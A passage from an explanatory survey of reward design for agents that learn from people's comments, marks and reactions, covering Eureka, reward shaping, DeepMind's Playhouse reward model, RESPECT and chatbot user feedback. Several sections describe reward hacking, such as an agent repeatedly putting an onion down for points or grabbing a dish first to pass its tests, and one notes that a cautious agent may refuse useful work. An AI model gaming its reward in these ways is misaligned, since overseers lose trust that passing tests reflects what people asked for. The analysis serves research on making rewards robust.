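*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how closely a person's ranking of different sets of behaviour matches the reward function's ranking. The paper warns that the result may mislead developers if people's stated preferences do not match what they think. For example, a player in the kitchen who is still annoyed about the dishes might mark down every clip in which the agent picks up a dish.

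The choice of clips matters too, because the player's answers about the first two would not have distinguished between the rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that chooses new test situations to reveal mistakes in a reward. In experiments with a simulated designer and a self-driving car, it worked better than choosing situations at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest. Some of the useful situations looked easy, including one where the reward led the self-driving car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

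Developers can also make the agent more cautious about its reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, which is most reliable in the situations the designer had in mind. The agent considers other goals that could have led someone to write the same reward, and avoids risks in unfamiliar situations where those goals conflict. This method suits a reward written after one complaint well, because the person had only that session in mind. However, a cautious agent may refuse to do useful things.

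### Bonuses that an agent can exploit

Eureka's squat-jumping robot is a mild case of reward hacking. It moved forward, as the reward required, but did not run. Each term that a language model adds to the reward function after a comment can create another opportunity for reward hacking.

One form of reward removes many of these opportunities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, had language models write code that estimates how promising each situation is, based on recorded play. The agent then receives an additional reward for moving to a more promising situation and loses it again for moving back:

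$$F(s, s') = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step, $\phi$ is the estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This $F$ is separate from Eureka's fitness function.

The agent described earlier received 3 points each time it put an onion on the shared counter, so it could collect points forever by picking the onion up and putting it down again. If a language model instead sets $\phi$ to 3 when an onion is on the counter and to 0 when none is there, this loop loses points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, putting the onion down earns 2.97 points and picking it up loses 3.

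Over a whole game, the additional rewards add up to a constant that depends on where the game started. They therefore affect how quickly the agent learns the best policy, but not which policy is best.

This protection also limits what developers can do with comments. A comment that passing onions over the counter would produce soups faster is a hint about reaching the existing goal, so developers can express it through $\phi$. But if the person wants the agent to leave the dishes alone even when that loses a few points, the comment changes the goal. Developers can express that only by changing the main reward, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

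### A reward tuned to one learning algorithm

People who design rewards by hand usually do so by trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues, 2023), in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they worked this way and 89% said their rewards were less than ideal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same habit among researchers who train self-driving cars. All eight research teams that described how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them until the training produced a satisfactory policy.

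A reward that someone adjusts in this way can become too closely fitted to the training method, a problem Booth and colleagues call overfitting. This can happen in Eureka because its search maximises $F(\mathcal{A}(R))$, which includes the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, so it looks for the reward that works best with that algorithm. The training summaries push the search further in this direction because they describe how well the algorithm is learning each part of the reward.

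Eureka's main experiments used one algorithm, PPO, with settings that other researchers had tuned for the expert-written rewards. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward can give very different results when only the settings change. During the search, they trained only one policy with each candidate reward, so a lucky run could also make a mediocre reward look good. They trained five policies with the final reward before reporting its performance. This guards against luck but not against overfitting to PPO.

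For an agent that people revise after many sessions, overfitting would cause trouble later. The reward code would accumulate some lines that express what people asked for and others that help one algorithm learn. Developers who switched to a better algorithm would want to keep only the lines that express requests, but the code might not show which those are. It would help to record the comment that led to each line and to put the learning aids in the $\phi$ term, where they cannot change the goal.

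### How much a comment can teach

A comment can be ambiguous and still contain far more information than a score. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how much faster an agent can learn from comments than from scores.

In one example from Xu and colleagues, an agent has to find a correct sequence of $L$ steps, with $|S|$ options at each step, and receives feedback after each attempt. They calculate how hard it is to learn from different kinds of feedback. Their measure is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each result could still surprise an agent that had understood all the earlier feedback. The last column of the table applies their formulas to ten steps with four options each, ignoring constant factors.

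| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Ten steps, four options |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether the whole sequence was correct | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 1,048,576 |
| Which step was the first mistake | $\lvert S\rvert \times L$ | 40 |
| What the agent should have done at that step | $L$ | 10 |
| The whole correct sequence | a constant | 1 |

Even a comment that only identifies when things went wrong makes the problem much easier. In a debriefing, asking the person when the trouble started and what the agent should have done may therefore be more useful than asking for a rating.

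The result depends on three assumptions: the correct explanation is among those the agent considers, the agent can tell when a comment contradicts an explanation, and the comments, though they can be noisy, don't consistently favour a wrong explanation. People's comments about agents could easily violate the third. If players always complain about the agent waiting by the pot, when the mistake was fetching a dish too early, more complaints will not lead the agent to the cause.

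The mathematics also covers a simpler problem than a cooperative game. In that problem, the agent makes a complete attempt, receives feedback and tries again, and its actions don't affect the situation it faces on the next attempt.

Experiments with reinforcement learning give some support to the idea that comments can help an agent learn. In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) trained networks by offline reinforcement learning. They attached comments to each step, some about the agent's last action and others about what it should do next. Across four sets of tasks, agents trained without comments scored 37.95% on average, while agents trained with both types scored 47.81%. When GPT-4 rephrased the comments in many different ways, the average rose to 57.95%.

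Software generated these comments by comparing each action with the choice of an expert agent that had access to hidden information; no person wrote them during play. A debrief transcript would contain only a few comments, and some would be wrong. The gain from rephrasing is still useful, because different people will describe the same fault in different words, and a developer can easily generate such variety.

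### With a human teammate

None of Eureka's 29 tasks includes a human teammate. In some, two robot hands pass an object to each other, but a single policy controls both hands, so it doesn't have to predict a partner's actions.

Eureka depends on a simulator in which robots can train up to a thousand times faster than usual. One automatic search trained up to 80 policies in less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. At ten thousand games per policy, training 80 policies on the Minecraft house-building task would take about 23 years of play on one server. The version with comments trains only five policies, but would still take about 17 months. Every game would also need a simulated partner, and adding a person makes the simulator much harder to build.

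The planning program that Liang and colleagues used to achieve one-minute exchanges would face the same obstacle. It can predict how a robot arm will move because the simulator contains the physics. In a kitchen, it would also have to predict when the other cook will put down an onion.

Having a teammate also gives the agent new ways to exploit a reward. For example, the agent can avoid the penalty for a duplicate dish by grabbing a dish before its partner does. If the person then fetches one out of habit, both cooks are holding dishes again, but the agent isn't penalised. This fault wouldn't appear in training if the simulated partner never fetched a second dish, so the agent would pass its tests and still repeat the behaviour the person had complained about.

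The language model could instead write a reward function that subtracts points for every moment when both cooks are holding dishes. The agent would then lose points even when the person caused the problem, and might put its own dish down whenever the person picked one up. Players would disagree about whether this is considerate or maddening, so the developer would have to ask them.

Collecting comments on a teammate also takes longer. The person who commented on the running robot only had to watch a video, but someone commenting on a teammate has to play with it. The four comments in Eureka's experiment would therefore require four sessions, with retraining after each one.

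## A reward model learned from annotated recordings of play

Reward code works well for a robot's speed or height, which a simulator can measure. It is much harder to write for a request like "set a cup down near me", because people can phrase the request in many ways and may disagree about what counts as near. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to predict people's judgements of recorded play and used its output as the reward. Their agent was small by current standards, but for one task they twice had people play with it, had raters judge the recordings, and retrained it.

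### The Playhouse

The Playhouse is a simulated house with randomly arranged rooms, furniture and toys. Two players move around it as virtual robots, pick things up and type messages to each other. One player, the setter, makes up instructions and questions, and the other, the solver, responds to them. Setters sometimes received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something", but they chose the object and the wording themselves. Each episode lasted five minutes.

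The researchers first trained a solver on recordings of two people playing together. They used behavioural cloning, the method that produced the simulated partners in the Overcooked experiment. Without this stage, the agent would have moved at random and given raters almost nothing to judge. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), by the same team, describes an earlier version trained on about 276,000 episodes. That version succeeded more than 70% of the time in live play, about three quarters of the rate for people in the same role.

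People then played as setters with the cloned agent. In some episodes, a second person watched. When the agent failed, this person took control, finished the task and handed control back, so the recording contains both the mistake and its correction.

### Marking moments in a recording

Raters watched the recordings from the solver's viewpoint, with the chat alongside, and could scan through an episode by moving the mouse. They clicked to mark a moment as positive if the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it. They marked it as negative if the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant.

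The raters' guidelines used the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom" as an example. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf were positive. Picking up a different object, wandering into another room and knocking things over were negative. Raters also marked what the solver typed, and a relevant question such as "The white or the red one?" counted as progress.

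In total, Abramson and colleagues collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

Unlike a score for the whole game, a mark shows when something went wrong, but like any rating it gives no reason.

### From marks to a reward

Many reward models learn from people's choices between two clips. This works badly when the clips have little in common, because a rater has no clear basis for preferring either. For example, the solver might build a tower in one Playhouse episode and answer questions about colours in another. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared moments within the same episode. If a rater marked progress, the model should give the episode a higher score after the mark than before it.

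The model reads everything the solver has seen and read up to a given moment and produces a number, the utility. Take two moments in an episode, with utility $u_1$ at the earlier one and $u_2$ at the later one. The model's error on this pair is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(u_2 - u_1) & \text{if all marks between them are positive} \\ -\ln \sigma(u_1 - u_2) & \text{if all marks between them are negative} \\ C\,(u_2 - u_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks between them} \end{cases}$$

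where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in utility into a probability and $C$ is a constant. Training adjusts the network to make these errors smaller. It ignores pairs that have both positive and negative marks between them.

Suppose the solver picks up the orange duck 45 seconds into an episode and drops it 20 seconds later. The table uses invented utilities for a partly trained model, with $C = 1$.

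| Moments compared | Marks between them | Utilities | Error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0:40 and 0:50 | Positive (picks up the duck) | 0.2, then 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0:50 and 1:00 | None | 0.5, then 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 1:00 and 1:10 | Negative (drops the duck) | 0.7, then 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 0:40 and 1:10 | Both | 0.2, then 1.0 | Ignored |

When the solver picks up the duck, the utility rises by 0.3. The model therefore gives a probability of $\sigma(0.3) = 0.57$ that the later moment is better, and the error is $-\ln 0.57$, or about 0.55. If training increased the difference to 1, the probability would rise to 0.73 and the error would fall to 0.31. The largest error comes from the drop, because the model gave the moment after it a higher utility than the moment before, and training will lower that later utility.

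The researchers also created artificial mistakes by pairing some episodes with an instruction from a different episode. The solver's actions then did not match the instruction, so the model had to learn to take it into account.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. As with the onion on the counter, an agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, as long as each drop lowers the utility as much as each pick-up raises it.

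The training does not guarantee this. If the solver picks up the duck, drops it and picks it up again, both kinds of mark fall between the two moments when it is holding the duck. The training ignores that pair, so the model could give the second moment a higher utility than the first. In principle, an agent could then earn points by repeatedly dropping and retrieving things.

### Practising with a recorded setter

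Abramson and colleagues trained the cloned agent by reinforcement learning with the new reward, while it continued to imitate recordings of people.

The software chose a recorded episode, recreated the house and replayed everything the setter had done and typed, while the agent was free to act differently from the original solver. This let the agent practise without a live person, but the recorded setter could not answer questions such as "Which duck?"

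The researchers also trained setters to imitate people. Solvers that had practised with these artificial setters did about as well in live play as those that had practised with recorded setters, but did worse on a set of difficult instructions.

Replaying a recording suits the Playhouse because a setter can give an instruction and then just watch. It would work less well in Overcooked, where a recorded cook would carry an onion to a pot that the new agent had already filled.

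### Results with people

People who played live with the retrained agent judged 89% of its interactions successful, which is 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). It did significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation and finished tasks faster. It improved more at following instructions than at answering questions.

Live scores may understate the difference between agents. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by the same team, people tend to give easier instructions to less capable agents.

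The researchers also trained an agent with hand-written rewards for six simple kinds of task, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. It did well on those tasks but struggled with people's own requests. This supports learning the reward when requests are open-ended, though a larger set of hand-written rewards might have done better.

The team tested agents by replaying a recorded episode up to a chosen point, usually just after an instruction, and then letting the agent take over. Raters watched the result and marked it as a success or a failure. This took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing did. It also ranked agents similarly to live testing, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for automatic tests on scripted tasks.

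A developer could use the same method as an acceptance test, much like the saved positions in the Catan project. But the setter stands still once the agent takes over, so the test cannot include conversations or tasks in which the agent hands the setter something.

### Two rounds of tower-building

For one type of request, building a tower, Abramson and colleagues repeated the whole process. They collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. People then played another 66,000 episodes with the new agent. The researchers added these to the earlier data and trained both the reward model and the agent again.

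The table shows how often raters judged the towers successful in the replay test, as reported in Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022).

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Agent trained by imitation | 28% |
| Agent after one round | 57% |
| Agent after two rounds | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The second round probably helped because its recordings showed the new agent's own mistakes, but it also more than doubled the amount of data. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another 66,000 episodes with the old agent.

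The human score is lower than one might expect for stacking toys. The team examined 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures in an earlier version of the replay test. In 25 cases the player had not tried to do the task, and in 13 they ran out of time. In another 41 the rating was wrong or debatable: 11 were successes marked as failures, 15 were rated too strictly and 15 were ambiguous. An agent can therefore outscore the average person partly by staying on task.

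### Wrong, late and short-sighted marks

In the replay tests, raters were close to 90% accurate on episodes for which the team already knew the right answer. Marking progress throughout an episode is a different task, but if raters were equally accurate at it, an average episode would contain one or two wrong marks. Such errors are rarely visible in the training data because most episodes had only one rater.

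If three raters judged each moment independently with 90% accuracy, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. It would also take three times as much work, and would not help if all three misunderstood the instruction in the same way.

Raters also sometimes clicked at the wrong time, but comparing many pairs of moments makes this less harmful. Suppose the solver picks up the duck halfway through an otherwise uneventful minute and the rater clicks three seconds late. About 90% of the pairs of moments in that minute still have the correct label, because neither moment falls in the three-second gap. The mislabeled pairs may teach the model to give the reward slightly late, for whatever the solver did after picking up the duck.

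Abramson and colleagues are more concerned about raters who judge only the immediate effect of an action. If the shelf is full, the solver may have to take something off it before adding the duck. A rater might mark this as a mistake, and the agent could learn to avoid a necessary step. The method also treats every mark as equally important, so abandoning a task counts no more than a small detour.

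The agent's training adds to this problem. The discount factor was 0.96, so a reward 50 steps later counts for only 13% of its value. At the earlier agent's rate of 3.75 decisions per second, 50 steps take about 13 seconds. The agent therefore depends on the reward model to detect small advances towards a distant goal.

### When the agent does something new

A reward model learns from recordings of particular agents, and retraining changes how the agent behaves. Abramson and colleagues warn that their model's scores are useful only for behaviour close to the current agent's. As the agent changes, people have to annotate more recordings.

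During training, the predicted reward rose by similar amounts on episodes the agent had practised and on those the researchers had held back. This shows that the agent had not just memorised its practice episodes, but not that the rewards were right, because the same model scored both sets. If the model mistakenly gave a high utility to holding a duck near a shelf, the agent could learn to do this in every house and its predicted reward would still rise.

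The live tests and the tower-building rounds are better evidence because people judged the new behaviour themselves. A developer can also check for this problem before the next session by having raters mark a sample of the retrained agent's episodes and comparing their marks with the reward model's scores.

### The cost in recordings

The 364,690 marked episodes contain about three and a half years of play, not counting the raters' time. Google DeepMind reports more than 25 years of interaction for the whole project, involving hundreds of participants.

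Tower-building alone took 121,000 episodes, or about 10,000 hours of play, which would take one person more than 27 years at an hour every evening. Developers therefore have to combine many people's recordings, and the reward model learns what raters in general consider progress. It will not learn that one player likes to fetch the dishes unless it has already learned enough to pick up such a preference from a handful of new annotations.

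### Letting a model do the marking

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for robots on comparisons between moments in the same recording, much as the Playhouse team did. Its annotations mark when a robot gets stuck, loses progress or recovers. For example, if the robot drops a cup, the model should score the moment after the drop lower than the moments before the drop and after the robot picks the cup up again.

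They combine these comparisons with a simple estimate of progress from successful recordings, in which the halfway point counts as 50%. The comparisons show which of two moments is better but not by how much. A model that continued its training on comparisons alone put moments in the right order more often than the combined version, but its scores varied so little that a robot trained with it would have received almost no reward.

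Nie and colleagues also tested the choice by Abramson and colleagues to compare moments instead of whole episodes. On four simulated tasks, the robots' success rate averaged 36.7% over training when the reward model learned from moments within a recording, compared with 19.4% when it learned from preferences between whole recordings and 19.6% when it used only the estimate of progress.

People and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that can also interpret images, annotated the recordings. They agreed on the main type of event 87.56% of the time in a set of 8,146 recordings. This suggests that a model could do much of the annotation, but GPT-5.6 Sol saved little human work in this study because people independently annotated every recording the researchers kept.

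Once trained, the reward model needed little annotation for new tasks. For each of six tasks on real robots, a person spent about one minute marking events in five imperfect recordings. On three tasks that involved inserting a part precisely, robots succeeded 60.0% of the time after half an hour of training, compared with 37.8% with the best rival reward model. The one minute doesn't include the work of building the model, which had already learned from about 20,000 hours of video as well as the annotated recordings.

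Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) skip training a reward model. In *ARS*, a general-purpose vision-language model proposes a timeline of events in a recording, and a second agent checks and revises the timeline before estimating the robot's progress. Several of the trained reward models they tested gave credit when a robot handled the wrong object, a mistake ARS made less often.

General-purpose models can also make basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grip a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave the attempt five out of five. If a developer used that score as a reward, training would reinforce the failure. Checking a sample of scores by hand would catch errors this obvious.

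In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) later trained a language-model agent for many virtual worlds, including the Playhouse. In one experiment, the language model Gemini invented tasks for the agent and scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions so that its scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings. This required far less human judgement than training the Playhouse reward model.

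This method was tested in ASKA, a survival game the agent had not trained on before. At first, the agent reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after repeated training it passed all of them. Gemini supplied both the reward and these test scores, so some of the improvement could come from the agent exploiting Gemini's mistakes. In a separate test where a person gave the instructions, an agent that had practised on tasks set by Gemini got much further in the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence that the agent had learned something useful.

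Researchers have not settled on one source of labels. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) covers methods that use people's labels for stages of a task, methods that use elapsed time, and methods that need no training.

These systems greatly reduce the work of judging whether an agent did what someone asked. They are less suited to complaints about a teammate, because a person's annoyance may not be visible in a video and is more likely to show in what they typed or said at the time.

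## Retraining on reactions found in past conversations

When an agent makes a mistake, the person playing with it often says "no, the other one" or "try again", or rephrases the request. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues at Cornell University (2024) used reactions like these to retrain an agent after it had played with people. In their method, called RESPECT, a language model read the old conversations and labelled each of the agent's actions by how the person had responded. Unlike the Playhouse team's method, RESPECT did not need raters to mark recordings.

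### A game of describing pictures

The person and the agent see the same ten pictures in different orders. The pictures are tangrams, abstract shapes that one person might describe as a bat and another as a lowercase "w". Three to five of them are targets, and only the person knows which. The person types descriptions, and the agent selects or deselects pictures. They win when the agent has selected every target and nothing else, and they lose if this takes more than ten messages.

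People usually describe one or two targets at a time, so most messages also contain a reaction to the agent's last choice. In one game, the person typed "correct. Now select the rabbit facing right". The agent chose the wrong picture, and the next message began "no that is a bird".

The agent was IDEFICS2-8B, an openly available image-and-text model with about eight billion parameters. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 90 successful turns from 25 games between two people, plus some artificial examples of deselecting a picture. It then won 31% of its games with people.

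In each round after that, an agent played about 330 games, or roughly 2,400 turns, with paid online workers. The researchers had the model label those turns, retrained the agent on the data collected so far and had it play again.

### Reading the reactions

The original IDEFICS2-8B, without any training on the game, labelled the person's reactions as positive or negative based on the text of the last few turns. In some versions, it could also label them neutral. According to its instructions, negative reactions often contain corrections or words such as "no" and "undo", while positive ones include "good", "yes" or moving on to the next target.

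The labelling model did not see the pictures, so it could not check whether the agent had picked the right one. It did not need to, because "no that is a bird" is a complaint whatever the picture looks like. RESPECT depends on a model being able to recognise that its partner is unhappy even when it plays badly.

To check the labels, human annotators judged about 1,000 turns per round. When the model labelled an action as positive, the annotators found a positive or neutral reaction more than 90% of the time. The more common error was a negative label when the person was satisfied, which accounted for about 15% of all labels. This happened, for example, when the person moved on to the next target without comment. These errors waste good examples, but they do not teach the agent anything false if training uses only the actions labelled positive.

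An agent can learn the wrong thing from a reaction even when the reaction is labeled correctly. Suppose the person asks for the bat and the agent selects the rabbit, which is also a target. The person may react positively because the rabbit had to be selected anyway, and the agent then learns that "bat" describes the rabbit.

### Six versions of the training

Chen and colleagues tried three training methods, each with two labels (positive and negative) and with three labels. The simplest, filtered fine-tuning, trains the agent to repeat the actions labelled positive and discards the rest. A weak agent can improve this way because it chooses partly at random and sometimes gets a difficult description right. Training on those successes makes it more likely to repeat them.

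The second method, reinforcement learning, also uses the negative labels. The third, KTO, is a published method for training on single outputs marked as desirable or undesirable. All six versions played three rounds. The table shows the percentage of games they won.

| Training method | Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 2 | 31.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
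| Filtered fine-tuning | 3 | 31.4 | 55.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 62.4 | 70.3 |
| KTO | 2 | 31.4 | 45.1 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| KTO | 3 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 66.1 |

Only the version at the top of the table continued for three more rounds, winning 77.1%, 77.3% and 81.9% of its games. With about 330 games per round, the last increase could be luck, and so could this version's lead over the three-label version in round 3, but the overall rise from 31% to 82% is far too large to be luck.

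The agents that ignored negative reactions did better than those that learned from them. Chen and colleagues point out that a negative reaction rules out one action without showing which was right. With ten pictures, the agent has 1,023 ways to change its selection, so a negative reaction still leaves 1,022.

KTO's poor result may have more to do with how the researchers used it. They retrained the other agents from scratch each round but kept adjusting the same KTO agent, and the two-label version began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". They suspect that more tuning would have helped.

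### The weight on a rejected action

In the reinforcement-learning versions, a positive label was worth 1, a neutral label 0 and a negative label −0.1. Each recorded action changes the network in the direction

$$c \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log P(a \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent now gives to action $a$ in situation $x$, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The weight $c$ is 1 for positive and neutral labels. For negative labels, it is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it.

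Suppose the agent gave an action a probability of 0.5 during the game, the person rejected it, and training has since lowered the probability to 0.1. The weight is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the action now counts as 0.2 × −0.1 = −0.02 instead of −0.1. One reason for the weight is that the record comes from an older agent and contains this mistake about five times as often as the current agent would make it.

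The weight also stops training from continuing to push down the probability of an action that has almost disappeared. Without it, training would aim to increase −0.1 × ln *P*, which is 0.07 when *P* is 0.5, 0.23 when *P* is 0.1 and 0.46 when *P* is 0.01. This value has no upper limit, so training could always gain by making a rare mistake rarer, perhaps damaging something useful in the process. With the weight, an action whose probability has fallen to 0.01 counts as only −0.002, and training mostly leaves it alone.

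The best agent in the experiment did not use any of this, because it never trained on negative labels.

### Checking whether the players had changed

The same 33 experienced workers played throughout the study, so they might have learned to write better descriptions. Their writing did change. With the best agent, for example, uses of phrases such as "try again" fell from 42 to 3 over the first three rounds.

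To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues brought back the original agent in the last round and randomly assigned games to it or to the latest one. The original agent won 33% of its games, up from 31% at the start, so the workers' practice had barely improved its results. The workers may still have picked up habits that suited the newer agents.

The retrained agent still played much worse than a human partner. Pairs of people won all 50 of their games and needed 4.6 turns on average, while the agent needed 6.7. Chen and colleagues think the agent did badly late in a game because the training credited each action only for the reaction to it, not for how the game ended. They also had fewer examples of late turns.

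### Why they did not train a reward model

Chen and colleagues judged that they had too little data to estimate a reward function. Without one, they could not score actions that the agent had not yet tried with a person, so the agent could not practise between rounds and could learn only from what it had already done.

In return, the method needed far less play than the Playhouse project did. By the last round, the best agent had trained on about 2,000 games averaging less than two minutes each, or at most about 67 hours of play.

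The comparison with the Playhouse makes RESPECT look better than it should, because choosing among ten pictures is a much smaller problem than moving around a house and building things. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agent learned only this game and probably lost some of its more general abilities. But a small group of regular players could supply 67 hours of play.

### Feedback buttons during play

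An earlier experiment at Cornell, described in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), asked people for their reactions directly. It used CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower collect matching sets of cards in a three-dimensional world. The person led by typing instructions, such as which card to fetch, and the agent followed. While watching the agent, the person could press a button for good or bad at any time.

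Over 11 rounds and 3,368 games, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The researchers tested the first agent again at the end, and it scored 70.4%, compared with 83.6% for the last agent in the same test. People's adaptation therefore explains about a fifth of the improvement. By the end, leaders were more often asking for one card at a time, which is easier for any follower.

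Each button press has to be matched to an action. Suhr and Artzi matched it to whatever the agent was doing 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the person's reaction time. 63% of actions received a reward this way. They then gave each action without feedback the reward of the next action that had feedback, if there was one within eight steps, and removed a few combinations that were usually mistakes. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82%, while the error rate stayed at about 7%.

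The rule allows for the delay in people's reactions. If the follower turns left and walks three steps towards the wrong card, the leader may not object until the third step, even though the turn was the mistake. But if the turn was right and the follower only walked too far, the rule wrongly applies the negative feedback to the turn as well. In a separate experiment with five versions of the agent, spreading the feedback made the agent learn slightly faster at first, but the version without it soon caught up.

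Negative feedback was useful here, unlike in RESPECT. In the fourth round, an agent trained without it carried out 76.8% of instructions correctly, compared with 81.0% for one trained with it. The number of possible actions may explain why the result differs from RESPECT's. The CerealBar agent has only five (forward, backward, left, right and stop), so ruling one out is much more informative than ruling out one of the 1,023 in RESPECT.

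The experiment also included an agent that began with about a quarter of the usual training examples. Over five rounds, it improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, a much bigger gain than the others. But people rated only 2% of its first games positively, and volunteers, unlike paid workers, might not come back for the second round with a partner like that.

### Complaints in ordinary conversations

In both games, the person had one clear goal and reacted to nearly everything the agent did. But chatbot users change the subject, ask for things that only they want, and often leave without comment.

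Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of the users' messages, 1.25% were praise, 26.51% retried a request with some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and 40.40% were new requests. Moving on to something new means that the agent got it right in the picture game, but in a chat it may also mean that the user gave up. RESPECT's best agent learned only from approval, so it would have little reliable material here.

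Jin and colleagues therefore concentrated on the complaints. They had a model rewrite each disappointing answer using the user's feedback, then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. They used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, and found this filtering essential. They also gave the model a summary of each user's preferences from earlier conversations. On four sets of reasoning problems, this kind of training raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that test, however, the feedback came from simulated users who used human annotators' earlier marks to point out the faulty step in each solution, and real users are rarely so precise.

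Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, searched whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Users also tended to thank the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests that it should have refused, so an agent that learned from praise would learn to answer more such requests.

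Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on new answers written by GPT-4o-mini. In one condition, they gave GPT-4o-mini the request and the user's complaint about the original answer, and in the others they gave it only the request. The table shows results for requests from WildChat. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer and more detailed ones. Higher scores are better on both tests, but the scales differ.

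| What the small models learned from | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to guess at the user's unstated wishes. That helps with a vague question but gets in the way when the instructions are complete.

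### A dispute about the judges

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback looks useless because the wrong judges have been assessing it. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without a user's comment about the error. They repeated the test with comments from 1,000 real conversations. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

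| Model and material | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

They then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which revision was better in the cases where only the one made with the comment had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time. It was not shown the user's comment, and when one model cannot find an error without help, another often misses it too. The judge tended to favour improvements in style instead.

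This is a good reason to distrust comparisons that rely on a language model's general impression, including some of those by Liu and colleagues. But the evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks in the table. A language model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed well with a human annotator's on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised individual answers without retraining a model. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but the drop on WildBench came from training, and they have not shown that biased judging explains it.

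An acceptance test that uses a language model to judge revisions made to an agent between sessions has the same weakness. The judge's input should at least include the complaint that the revision was meant to address.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the feedback that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, which was 47.9% of it. They discarded the rest as personal taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A company that trains one chatbot for everybody has to do this. Someone who wants an agent to suit one regular partner would keep all the feedback, and the personal part may be the more valuable.

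### Learning from a reply without labelling it

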